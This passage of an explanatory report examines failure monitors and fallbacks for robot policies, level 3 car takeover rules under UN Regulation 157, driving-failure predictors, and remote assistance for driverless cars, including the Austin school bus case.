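Rogers and colleagues restarted runs from saved simulator states to find when a task was lost. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, used the same technique to compare responses to an alarm. They recorded 1,562 simulated runs of two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA called OpenVLA-OFT, and saved a state every 8 or 10 steps. They then restored 10,083 of these states and ran each forward several times, producing 128,340 branches.

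In some branches, the policy continued. In others, the robot first followed a fixed recovery script. It froze, lowered its hand and let go if the gripper had been closed, backed away, and then returned control to the policy. Small random changes to the arm's movements made the branches differ. Every branch had to finish within the original limit of 220 steps, so the script used time that the policy might have needed.

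Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues define the recoverability horizon as the latest saved state from which the robot still has a good chance of success. In their main analysis, a good chance means a cautious estimate of at least 50%, so success in exactly half the branches is not enough. In one failed run, the horizon for continuing was step 48, and by the next saved state, step 56, the chance was too low.

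OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. Only 14 of those runs contained any saved state from which continuing had a good chance of success. Adding the recovery script as an option raised that number to 34 and moved the median horizon from step 44 to step 64. In the other 32 runs, neither continuing nor the recovery script had a good chance from any saved state, so even a perfectly timed alarm would have helped little.

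The horizon also tended to pass before anything looked wrong. The horizon for continuing came a median of 7 steps after the robot first tried to grasp something and 34 steps before it dropped an object, so a monitor that detects dropped objects would usually raise the alarm too late.

The script did not help π0.5. Continuing and the script each met the criterion in 25 of 55 failures, but the median horizon was step 90 for continuing and step 70 for the script. The script did worse than continuing when the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements. In one such test, continuing could recover 50 of 51 failures and the script could recover 43. Whether a state is recoverable depends on which fallback is available, as with the safe region in the Simplex architecture.

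When the response was to continue, all the monitors raised more than half of their alarms after the horizon, when the run could no longer be saved. This counts only failures that had both an alarm and a horizon. With OpenVLA-OFT, alarms at random moments also came too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, because the chance to save a run often disappears before the run is half over. The monitors' late alarms may therefore reflect how early that chance disappears as well as poor timing.

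### The price of a false alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the robot, reset the scene and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out when this leads to a lower total penalty than never intervening. They assign a penalty of 1 to each reset and a penalty for time, scaled so that a successful run of median length adds 0.1. A failing run that nobody stops continues to the time limit and then needs a reset anyway, so a correct alarm saves only the remaining time. A false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt, which may also fail.

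The two sides balance at a false-alarm rate of

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × [d · c · (T − t)] / (Δ + C)

where Δ = 1 + c · (t′ − T′). The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT with a simple monitor that counts how long the robot's hand has stayed in roughly the same place.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail | 0.137 |
| d | Share of failures that set off the alarm | 0.879 |
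| c | Cost of one step, in resets | 0.00103 |
| T | Length of a failed run | 220 steps |
| t | Average time of the alarm in a failed run | Step 133 |
| t′ | Average time of a false alarm | Step 61.9 |
| T′ | Average length of the falsely stopped runs, had they continued | 116 steps |
| Δ | Cost of a reset, minus the time saved by stopping a good run early | 0.944 |
| C | Average cost of completing a task if nobody ever intervenes | 0.297 |

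Stopping a failure at step 133 saves 87 steps, worth 0.090 resets. The monitor catches 87.9% of failures, so it saves an average of 0.079 resets per failure. A false alarm costs 0.944 + 0.297 = 1.241 resets. There are 0.137 / 0.863 = 0.159 failures for every success, which gives

f* = 0.159 × 0.079 / 1.241 = 0.010

The monitor therefore helps only if it raises false alarms in no more than about 1% of successful runs. Its threshold was set for a 5% rate, and the actual rate was 7.25%. Each completed task required 0.0835 more resets than it would have without a monitor.

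Better detection raises the limit on false alarms only a little. An ideal detector would catch every failure at step 0 and save all 220 steps, but the highest acceptable false-alarm rate would still be only 2.8% to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5, depending on when the false alarms come. The limit is this low because few runs fail and a reset takes ten times as long as a typical successful run.

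This did not show up in the usual measures of a monitor. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared 15 combinations of monitor and test set, using five measures of detection and timing. The results favoured the monitor in 61 of 75 cases, but acting on the alarms was not clearly better than ignoring them in any of the 15 combinations. A monitor modelled on *SAFE* ranked failures well, but its false-alarm rate averaged 26.5% against a target of 5%. With OpenVLA-OFT, a rule that used no sensors and stopped every unfinished run at step 168 was only 0.004 resets worse than never intervening, and much better than the monitor in the table.

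Changing the response to an alarm helped more than changing the monitor. When the same alarms triggered the recovery script instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, no monitor clearly beat doing nothing in the two main tests. Alarms sometimes helped where failures were more common. The *SAFE*-style monitor lowered the cost in three of six evaluations on the weakened policies, and lowered it most where 34% of runs failed.

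### When a failure breaks something

All 262 failures in these experiments were timeouts, and the cost model doesn't include damage. The ceiling of 2.0% to 3.3% therefore applies to a robot whose failures waste only time, and shouldn't be used for a machine that can hit someone.

Suppose that each failure also does damage worth K resets, and that a correct alarm prevents it. The saving per caught failure rises by K. The cost of never intervening rises too, by K · p / (1 − p), because someone has to pay for the damage before each task is finally completed. The formula becomes

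f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d · [c · (T − t) + K] / [Δ + C + K · p / (1 − p)]

With the other values from the table unchanged, the affordable false-alarm rates are as follows.

| Damage per failure | Hand-movement monitor | Ideal detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| As costly as 1 reset | 10.9% | 13.9% |
| As costly as 10 resets | 50% | 57% |

The monitor, with a false-alarm rate of 7.25%, is worth having even if a failure is only as bad as one reset. As failures get worse, the highest false-alarm rate at which it is still worth having approaches the share of failures it catches, here 88%. At a false-alarm rate of 88%, the monitor would stop the same share of good runs as bad ones, so it would be no better than stopping runs at random.

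The alarm still has to come before the damage. If half of the monitor's correct alarms came too late to prevent it, the limit for damage as bad as one reset would fall from 10.9% to 5.9%, and the monitor would again do more harm than good. In a car, a false alarm is also worse because it risks a rear-end collision.

### Calling a stronger policy

A gate can also hand control to a better policy instead of stopping the robot. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tested this in simulation with SmolVLA as the everyday policy and π0.5, about nine times larger, as the fallback. A small network estimates the chance of failure from SmolVLA's features, with an AUROC of 0.764 over the first 30% of each run. When the estimate rises above a threshold, π0.5 takes over for at least 30 steps, and SmolVLA gets control back once the estimate has stayed below a lower threshold.

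A stronger policy might help no matter when it takes over, so Chen included two controls. One gave π0.5 the same amount of control at similar stages of the run but ignored the failure score. The other switched to π0.5 at random moments, at the same rate as the real gate. Chen tested every arrangement from the same 700 starting situations. SmolVLA alone succeeded in 54 of them.

| When π0.5 takes over | Failures recovered | Successes lost | Overall success |
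|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | None | 7.7% |
| When the failure score is high | 65 of 646 (10.1%) | 10 of 54 | 15.6% |
| Same budget, ignoring the score | 30 of 646 (4.6%) | 17 of 54 | 9.6% |
| At random, at the same rate | 33 of 646 (5.1%) | 10 of 54 | 11.0% |
| Always | 206 of 646 (31.9%) | 8 of 54 | 36.0% |

Using the score to time handovers recovered about twice as many failures with the same budget, which is good evidence that the timing mattered. But nine in ten failures were still not recovered, partly because π0.5 was a limited fallback. It recovered under a third of them even when it controlled the robot from the start. Chen also tested a method that returns to an earlier point and lets SmolVLA try again, which recovered 15.5% without help from π0.5. A real robot can't always go back, for instance after breaking a glass.

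The size of the lead is uncertain too. The simulator gave slightly different results on different computers, and Chen had repeated results for 212 of the 700 situations. The score stayed ahead of both controls in all 2,000 random selections from those results, but its typical lead shrank from about 5 percentage points to about 2.5.

The benefit Vasudev and colleagues calculate depends heavily on SmolVLA being so weak. With a recovery rate of 10.1% and a disruption rate of 18.5% (10 of 54), switching policies helps only if the everyday policy fails in more than about 65% of runs. SmolVLA failed in 92%. A better everyday policy might lose fewer of its successes, and 54 runs are too few to estimate the disruption rate precisely. Still, these results don't show that the same gate would help a policy that usually succeeds.

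### Recovery as the bottleneck

The best results come from a supervisor that tries the mildest response first. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboHarness-Zero, in which the vision-language model GPT-6 Astra supervises a robot policy (Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in the main test) in a simulated kitchen. If the robot goes 120 steps without visible progress, the supervisor reviews the scene and may reword the instruction. After two failed physical attempts, such as missed grasps, it may write code to move the arm briefly itself before handing control back to the policy.

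In one scene, the robot was told to put a suitable tool for peeling a cucumber on the cutting board, and it picked up a knife. The supervisor named the green-handled peeler, but the robot still delivered the knife. The policy finished the task only after the supervisor guided the gripper to the peeler.

Over 200 scenes, the success rate rose from 57.5% without the supervisor to 70.5% with it. With the supervisor, the robot completed 37 of the 85 scenes that the policy had failed alone, but failed 11 of the 115 that the policy had completed. Some of these changes would have happened anyway. Shen and colleagues also ran a control without GPT-6 Astra, in which the software repeated the original instruction every 160 steps. In the control, the robot completed 15 of the same 37 scenes and failed the same 11. But it completed only 113 scenes in total, compared with 141 with the supervisor, so most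 of the overall gain seems to come from the supervisor's decisions.

Detecting trouble was easier than correcting it. The supervisor intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes in which the robot failed both with and without help. Shen and colleagues also examined 35 failed attempts at individual skills, such as grasping, from runs with a weaker supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol. After the intervention, the robot recovered in 11 cases and left the step unfinished in 22; the other two were unclear. Sometimes the corrective grasp missed. In other cases, the policy could not find its target from where the supervisor had left the arm.

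Soddy, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with another policy, MemoryVLA, in *Predictable Before Action, Resistant to Correction*. Shen and colleagues report that the team could predict MemoryVLA's failures early, but that none of the four interventions it tried reliably improved success.

Training a model specifically for recovery may help. *FailSafe* (2025) describes a way to generate examples of failures paired with the movements that correct them. A vision-language model trained on these examples then assists a robot policy. On three simulated tasks, this model raised OpenVLA's success rate by 22.6% on average. The gains were smaller for two policies that were already stronger, 8.0% for OpenVLA-OFT and 4.0% for π0-FAST.

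A stronger policy has fewer failures to rescue and more successes to lose. Shen and colleagues put this as a minimum share of the policy's own successes that must survive supervision:

minimum share kept = 1 − [(1 − b) / b] × s

If a policy succeeds 57.5% of the time on its own and supervision rescues 43.5% of its failures, supervision breaks even when 68% of the policy's successes remain successes under supervision. In the test, 90% did. For a policy that succeeds 95% of the time on its own, the same rescue rate would require about 98% to remain successes.

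## What happens when the fallback is the person in the driver's seat?

The driver of a level 3 car may be watching a film when the takeover request comes, so the car must keep driving safely until the driver responds or the car stops.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for this handover. It covers systems that steer and control speed on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic, which in practice means motorways. The first version took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, which the amended text of January 2023 raised to 130 km/h. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

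### From the request to the stop

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The sequence has four steps:

1. **Request.** The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. It also shuts off films, games and anything else unrelated to driving on its built-in screens.
2. **Escalation.** Within 4 seconds, the warnings become stronger and include one that the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still.
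3. **Response.** The driver takes hold of the wheel, and the system switches off once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive. A driver who is holding the wheel can also override the system by steering, braking or accelerating.
4. **Stop.** If the driver does not respond, the car begins a stopping manoeuvre, no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

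Between the takeover request and the stopping manoeuvre, the system must keep driving. It may slow down but must not stop unless the situation requires it. It must brake hard or swerve if a collision is imminent. After a severe fault, it may start the stopping manoeuvre immediately.

The car should stop wherever the risk is lowest, for example on the hard shoulder. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, while slower ones may stop in their own lane. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, the system stays off until the driver restarts the engine.

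If the car knows about an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event without the driver's help. Suppose a car at 130 km/h waits 10 seconds for the driver and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It travels 361 metres while waiting and 163 metres while braking, so the request must come at least 524 metres, or 19 seconds, before the exit. At 60 km/h, the figures are 201 metres and about 14 seconds.

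When something unexpected happens, the car has to make the takeover request as soon as it detects the event, which may leave the driver much less time. If roadworks come into view 200 metres ahead, a car at 130 km/h reaches them in five and a half seconds. The system then has to slow down or stop, whatever the driver does.

### What triggers a request

The regulation lists many of the triggers.

| Trigger | Examples |
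|---|---|
| Planned end of automated driving | The motorway exit on the route |
| Unplanned event | Roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings, a load falling from a truck |
| Fault | A failed sensor, loss of the data needed to plan a path |
| Driver not ready | Out of the seat for more than a second, seat belt unbuckled, no recent sign of being available |
| Driver input | Pressing the brake or accelerator, switching on the indicator |

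The car monitors the driver as well as the road. It may treat the driver as available only if it has detected at least two kinds of sign, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it makes a takeover request. At the slowest these limits allow, a driver who falls asleep could go 55 seconds before the car begins to stop: 30 before the warning, 15 during it and 10 after the takeover request. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 2 kilometres in that time. Manufacturers can use shorter intervals, and a camera that detects closed eyes could trigger the warning much sooner.

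None of these triggers requires a novelty score or a failure score. A car may well use a neural network to recognise roadworks or missing lane markings, but recognising a named condition does not measure how unfamiliar the whole scene is. Manufacturers must declare in their approval documents which types of situation lead to a request, but they mostly tell the public about speed, roads and weather. There is therefore no public basis for assuming that a learned novelty score triggers requests in these cars.

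### Few level 3 cars are left

In 2025, only Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Honda had level 3 production models on the road, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Level 3 Autonomy in a Car Quick Facts*. Two have since dropped the feature from new models.

Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported in January 2026 that Mercedes had shelved its Drive Pilot system for the time being. According to WardsAuto, the US version worked only in California and Nevada, and only up to 40 mph. The German version reached 95 km/h. Heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* suggests that too few customers wanted a system that had so many restrictions and could require them to take over within a few seconds. Mercedes now offers a level 2 system instead, which drives in more places but requires constant supervision by the driver.

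BMW introduced its Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024 as a 6,000-euro option for the 7 Series. It worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW would drop it with the revised model in April 2026. According to Heise's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW cited limited benefit to customers and low demand. S&P Global (2026) says such level 3 systems needed good weather and approved motorways, and that customers were disappointed by how regularly they deactivated. Frequent handovers can therefore make a product unattractive even if every one is safe.

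In China, level 3 is still at the pilot stage. TechNode's *China grants market access to its first batch of L3 autonomous driving* (2025) covers the first two approvals, for a Changan car limited to 50 km/h in congested traffic and a car from BAIC's Arcfox brand. By mid-October 2026, the Arcfox pilot fleet had driven more than 150,000 kilometres on designated routes, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

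Changan expects to mass-produce level 3 cars in 2027 (Gasgoo, *Zhao Fei*, 2026). Volkswagen is also aiming for 2027, but its current permit covers only testing (Lambert, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026). China's mandatory safety standard for levels 3 and 4 takes effect in July of that year (AutoTechInsight, *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard*). General Motors plans to start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, 2026).

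### Predicting when a driving network will be wrong

Researchers have tried to give drivers earlier warning by training a network to predict when the driving system will fail. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) began with a driving network that uses camera images and recent driving data to choose a speed and a steering-wheel angle. They counted a moment as a failure if either choice differed too much from what a human driver had done. SafeDAgger defines an unsafe situation similarly, but Hecker and colleagues trained their monitor to predict whether a failure would happen within the next two seconds.

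Their data came from about 150,000 driving sequences recorded in Switzerland. They trained the driving network on one third and the monitor on another, then tested both on the rest. The split matters because the driving network makes unusually few mistakes on its own training data.

In the test, the monitor picked out the scenes most likely to go wrong, and the human driver took over in those scenes. The table shows how much safer this was than a system that handed over at regular intervals for the same share of the time. The columns use three definitions of failure, from strict to loose.

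| Share of time the human drives | Off by 5° or 2 km/h | Off by 7° or 3 km/h | Off by 10° or 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 23.1% | 52.5% |
| 25% | 19.0% | 64.7% | 153.7% |
| 40% | 34.9% | 116.2% | 349.9% |

The 153.7% gain probably compares how many failures were left, since the share of failures avoided cannot exceed 100%. If so, regular handovers left about two and a half times as many failures as the monitor did. The monitor also did better than a score based on dropout.

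The gains are smallest under the strict definition, and Hecker and colleagues suspect that noise in the recordings of human driving is the reason. The driving network's steering was also off by 3.66 degrees on average, so a 5-degree limit counts many fairly ordinary errors as failures.

Some of the "failures" were not dangerous. The driving network had no route information, so at an intersection it might go straight on where the human had turned. Intersections were among the places where it failed most often.

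The test also made the handover look easier than it would be, because it used recordings and assumed that the human took over instantly and drove without error. Hecker and colleagues give no false-alarm rate and did not count the handovers. If the human drove for a quarter of each hour in stretches of 10 seconds, they would have to take over 90 times an hour.

### Learning from BMW's test drives

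Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, used more realistic failures. BMW had driven prototype automated cars around Munich for six months with a safety driver at the wheel. Kuhn collected the 10 seconds before each of 2,549 disengagements, in which either the automated system switched itself off or the safety driver took over, and the same number of 10-second sequences from uninterrupted driving. The recordings cover city streets and motorways in sun, rain, fog and snow.

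Kuhn trained three classifiers to tell the two kinds of sequence apart:

- One uses the car's motion: its speed, steering angle, acceleration and rate of turn.
- Another uses the differences between successive camera images, which show what is moving.
- The third uses the paths the car planned. A car that keeps changing its plan may be in trouble, an idea that the robot monitor STAC also relies on.

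The final failure score is the average of the three classifiers' estimates, smoothed over 3 seconds. The system predicts a failure when the score exceeds 0.5. Half of the sequences ended in a disengagement, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Input | Accuracy | AUROC | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion of the car | 78.8% | 0.852 | 3.8 ms |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 0.872 | 5.9 ms |
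| Camera images | 85.1% | 0.915 | 59.5 ms |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 | 69.2 ms |

The combined system caught over 86% of failures seven seconds before a disengagement, with a false-positive rate below 15%. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version that did not use the planned paths. It had an accuracy of over 85% seven seconds ahead, with 20% false positives. The 2022 test could not measure longer warnings because each sequence lasted 10 seconds and the classifiers needed the first three as input.

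The combined system was nearly as accurate seven seconds ahead as it was just before the disengagement. Kuhn's system may have been detecting difficult places, just as Stocco and Calzana's monitor may mostly have detected bad weather. On average, the cars drove noticeably faster in the uninterrupted sequences, which suggests that many of the disengagements happened in slower, more complicated traffic. A monitor that detects busy junctions would score well on this test without predicting which visit to a junction will end in a disengagement.

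The labels are also imperfect, because a cautious safety driver may take over when the car would have handled the situation, and an inattentive one may miss a real failure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes both kinds of error in disengagement data, which companies testing in California have had to report.

A false-positive rate of 15% would be far too high for a car on the road. An hour contains 360 ten-second stretches, so a monitor that raised a false alarm in 15% of them would give the driver about 54 false alarms an hour. If that hour included one real disengagement, fewer than one alarm in 50 would be correct.

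### Hands on the wheel, mind on the road

A driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is happening. Under the regulation, a driver who takes the wheel after a request counts as attentive if their gaze is mainly on the road ahead, they are looking in the mirrors, or their head movements are mainly directed towards driving. These checks only track where the driver is looking, so they cannot establish whether the driver has noticed a motorcycle in the next lane or worked out why the car requested the handover.

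Responding quickly can even leave the driver with less time. If someone looks up from a book and takes the wheel after three seconds, the system switches off, and they lose the other seven seconds or more in which the car would have kept driving. The regulation forbids the car to switch automatically to another function that keeps steering or controlling speed, although emergency braking stays on and steering support may fade out gradually. It might be safer for the driver to look around before taking the wheel, but an escalating alarm encourages them to take it immediately.

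Distraction makes the problem worse. Shutting off the built-in screens removes one distraction, but not a phone or laptop, which the driver also has to put down before steering. The availability checks do not help much either, because a driver absorbed in a film still blinks and moves.

How often the car requests a takeover also matters. Hecker and colleagues argue that many drivers would prefer no automation to a car that occasionally hands control back, since they would have to keep paying attention through long, boring stretches. They add that the problem grows as the automation improves, because the driver has even less to do between requests. Frequent false alarms may also make drivers respond more slowly to the next request or stop using the system. Hecker and colleagues suggest giving a short reason with each request, such as a narrowing road, to reduce confusion.

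### Is seven seconds enough?

The other predictors Kuhn reviews give only a few seconds' warning. One system, by Fridman and colleagues, compared Tesla's Autopilot with a separate steering network and predicted disengagements five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy. Another, by Michelmore and colleagues, used dropout to predict 73% of crashes in a driving simulator three seconds ahead. Kuhn cites a figure of up to half a minute for a level 3 driver to regain control, though many drivers will be much faster.

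| | Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Hecker and colleagues' warning | Up to 2 s | 72 m |
| Michelmore and colleagues' warning | 3 s | 108 m |
| Fridman and colleagues' warning | 5 s | 181 m |
| Kuhn's warning | 7 s | 253 m |
| Earliest normal start of the stopping manoeuvre | 10 s | 361 m |
| Slowest return to control cited by Kuhn | 30 s | 1,083 m |

A two-second warning may help someone who is already watching the road, but it is too short for a driver who has to put something down and look up. Seven seconds could be enough for some drivers, but the regulation normally gives them 10 before the car may begin to stop. If a learned monitor made the request seven seconds before the driving system failed, a driver who needed all 10 would spend the last three in a car whose driving system had already failed.

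The warning would be more useful if the car also started to slow down at once, as the regulation allows. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car at 130 km/h would slow to about 29 km/h in seven seconds. A car at 60 km/h could stop in just over four seconds, although the regulation allows such an early stop only if the situation requires it or after a severe fault. Slowing down makes the outcome depend less on how quickly the driver reacts, but a car that braked like this 54 times an hour on a motorway would endanger everyone behind it.

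## What happens when a driverless car asks a remote person for help?

A level 4 car has nobody in the driver's seat to hand control to. When its software can't resolve a situation, the car can contact a person at a desk, who may be in another state or country. Most companies limit that person to remote assistance, which means advising the car while it continues to drive itself. Remote driving, in which the person controls the car's motion directly, is much rarer.

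In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how their remote staff work. All seven replied, Aurora with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). In March, Markey's office published *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report that draws on the replies and some follow-up correspondence.

### One request, step by step

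Motional's letter gives a clear example, in which a robotaxi meets unusual traffic controls in a pickup area.

1. **Trigger.** The software recognises that the situation is out of the ordinary, and the car comes to a safe stop.
2. **Request.** The car sends Motional's centre in Las Vegas a description of the situation and the plan it proposes.
3. **Answer.** The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked area.
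4. **Check.** The car compares the answer with what its sensors detect at that moment. If there is an object in the path, it stays put, whatever the agent suggested.
5. **Resolution.** The car carries out the manoeuvre. If the agent cannot solve the problem, the car remains in a minimal risk condition, and Motional may send someone to it.

Waymo's procedure is similar, but its cars ask narrower questions. The software matches each request with a free agent certified for that type of question. Agents do not watch particular cars, and after answering they return to a pool to wait for the next request. Waymo cites a video in which a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.

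Motional also uses plans that its agents have reviewed as training data, much as interactive imitation learning uses a teacher's corrections.

### What the car does while it waits

Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they ask for help. Waymo writes that its cars stay in control and keep making decisions while they wait for an answer, which takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Waymo also says in its letter that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, and that it may ask even when it could confidently proceed.

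Such a request is more like asking for a second opinion than handing over control. If the car doesn't need the answer, it has taken up only a few seconds of an agent's time, whereas the robot arms in *RESCUE* need a full reset. Waymo can therefore set a low threshold for asking. But the company gives no figure for the "vast majority", and the car may settle a question by itself and still get it wrong. Waymo's letter includes no comparison of the car's own answers with the agents', which would show how often the car was right.

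If no answer comes, an Aurora truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, Zoox, Nuro and Motional also describe ways for their vehicles to pull over or stop safely without a connection. Markey's staff take this as evidence that the cars depend on remote help, while the companies conclude that the cars are safe without it. Both can be right, because a car may be able to stop safely without help but need it to finish its trip.

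Stopping is not always safe. Waymo has developed a tool for a car that has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

### Advice, approval and remote driving

The table draws on the companies' letters and the delays they reported to Markey's staff. Delay, or latency, is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the remote person.

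| Company | What the remote person may do | Remote driving | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve those the vehicle proposes | No | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest a path, direct the car to a safe stop | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
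| Nuro | Give limited input in a fixed format | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car forward or back | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | No, but see the 2 mph tool above | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla explains in its letter that an operator may drive the car only after every other kind of help has failed. The car must be moving at 2 mph or less, and its software must grant access. This is meant to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for Tesla's field staff or the emergency services.

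Advice and driving are less distinct than the companies' wording suggests. Tesla lists short nudges among its ordinary commands, and Waymo does not count its 2 mph tool as remote driving, but both let a person decide when a stopped car moves and roughly where. Nobody steers continuously from a video feed, as they would in full remote driving.

### What triggers a request?

The companies describe what triggers a request for help only in general terms. Waymo's cars ask in ambiguous situations, Nuro's when they encounter uncertainty or something unusual, and Motional's in "an ambiguous or novel situation". Aurora's trucks send requests "in certain scenarios". None of the seven letters describes a score, threshold or rule, so it is unknown whether a learned novelty score triggers any of these requests.

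Some requests seem to have other kinds of trigger. May Mobility's vehicles ask for approval when a manoeuvre may take them outside their pre-approved driving behaviour, which a fixed rule could detect. At Motional, about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6%, which Motional attributes to its cars getting better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. The obstacles are presumably as strange as before, so the trigger may depend more on whether the car has a workable plan than on how unfamiliar the scene looks. But the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common.

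All seven companies also declined to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Waymo, May Mobility and Tesla cited trade secrets or confidential business information. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests themselves.

### Why a short delay matters less for advice

A remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and each command takes time to reach the car. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, the car travels for half a second before it can respond to anything new, even if the driver reacts instantly. In that time it covers 6.7 metres at 30 mph and 2.2 metres at 10 mph, which is one reason to keep remote driving slow.

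When a remote agent gives advice, their thinking time matters more than the connection delay. If an agent needs five seconds to study the scene and answer, Waymo's median delays bring the whole exchange to 5.3 seconds from a US centre and 5.5 seconds from one abroad. The scene can change far more in those five seconds than in the extra fifth of a second. The car therefore has to check the advice against its surroundings just before acting on it, however fast the connection is.

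Senator Edward J. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. An earlier letter from his office said only that such a delay can reduce driving performance. In the March report, the staff acknowledge that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote *assistance* dangerous, but they warn that milliseconds can count when a car suddenly needs guidance in a dangerous situation.

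The companies reply that their cars do not wait for guidance in an emergency. Waymo writes that requests are not meant to help avoid collisions. This is consistent with a January 2026 collision in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo braked but hit a child who had run into the road near a school. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that a remote agent called 911 after the impact and later directed the car to the kerb.

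### A wrong answer about a school bus

The companies told Markey that their vehicles can reject bad advice. Waymo's software is supposed to reject suggested paths that are unsafe under current conditions. Zoox went further and promised that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

A case in Austin, Texas, shows the limits of this safeguard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo approached from the opposite direction as a school bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

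The car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, all with human drivers, also passed the bus during the stop, and nobody crashed.

The car's first response was correct, but the remote agent's answer reversed it. A check for obstacles might not have helped, because the lane may have been clear and the danger was that a child might step into it. Since the car had asked about the signals, it may have had no firm estimate of its own to overrule the agent. Rejecting unsafe advice works when the car can detect the danger itself, as with the cyclist in Waymo's video, but it offers much less protection when the advice answers a question the car could not settle.

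Software could treat the answer as evidence instead of an instruction. Suppose the car puts the chance of active signals at 70%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 0.045

or about 1 in 22. That is too high for a car to drive past children, especially when waiting costs so little. A second, independent "No" would lower it to about 1 in 1,000. Two agents looking at the same unclear picture might make the same mistake, though, so the real improvement would be smaller. The NTSB has not described how Waymo's software weighed the reply.

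The question is also a clue to what triggered it, because it is about a named type of object and the state of its lights. That suggests an uncertain classifier or a rule for school buses more than a general measure of unfamiliarity.

Markey's staff used the case to question whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The NTSB says the agent was in Novi, Michigan, so this was not one of Waymo's overseas staff. A delay of a fraction of a second is also unlikely to be the cause, since four cars drove past the bus after the Waymo stopped and before the agent answered. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

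Wrong advice may explain only some of Waymo's trouble with school buses. In December 2025, the company recalled 3,067 vehicles to update software that could make them pass a stopped school bus after first slowing or stopping. Waymo said it had finished the update in November, two months before the Austin case. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began reviewing whether the update had worked. NHTSA found that most of the incidents happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Neither statement shows how many of the cars had first asked an agent for help.

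### Agents abroad and the rules so far

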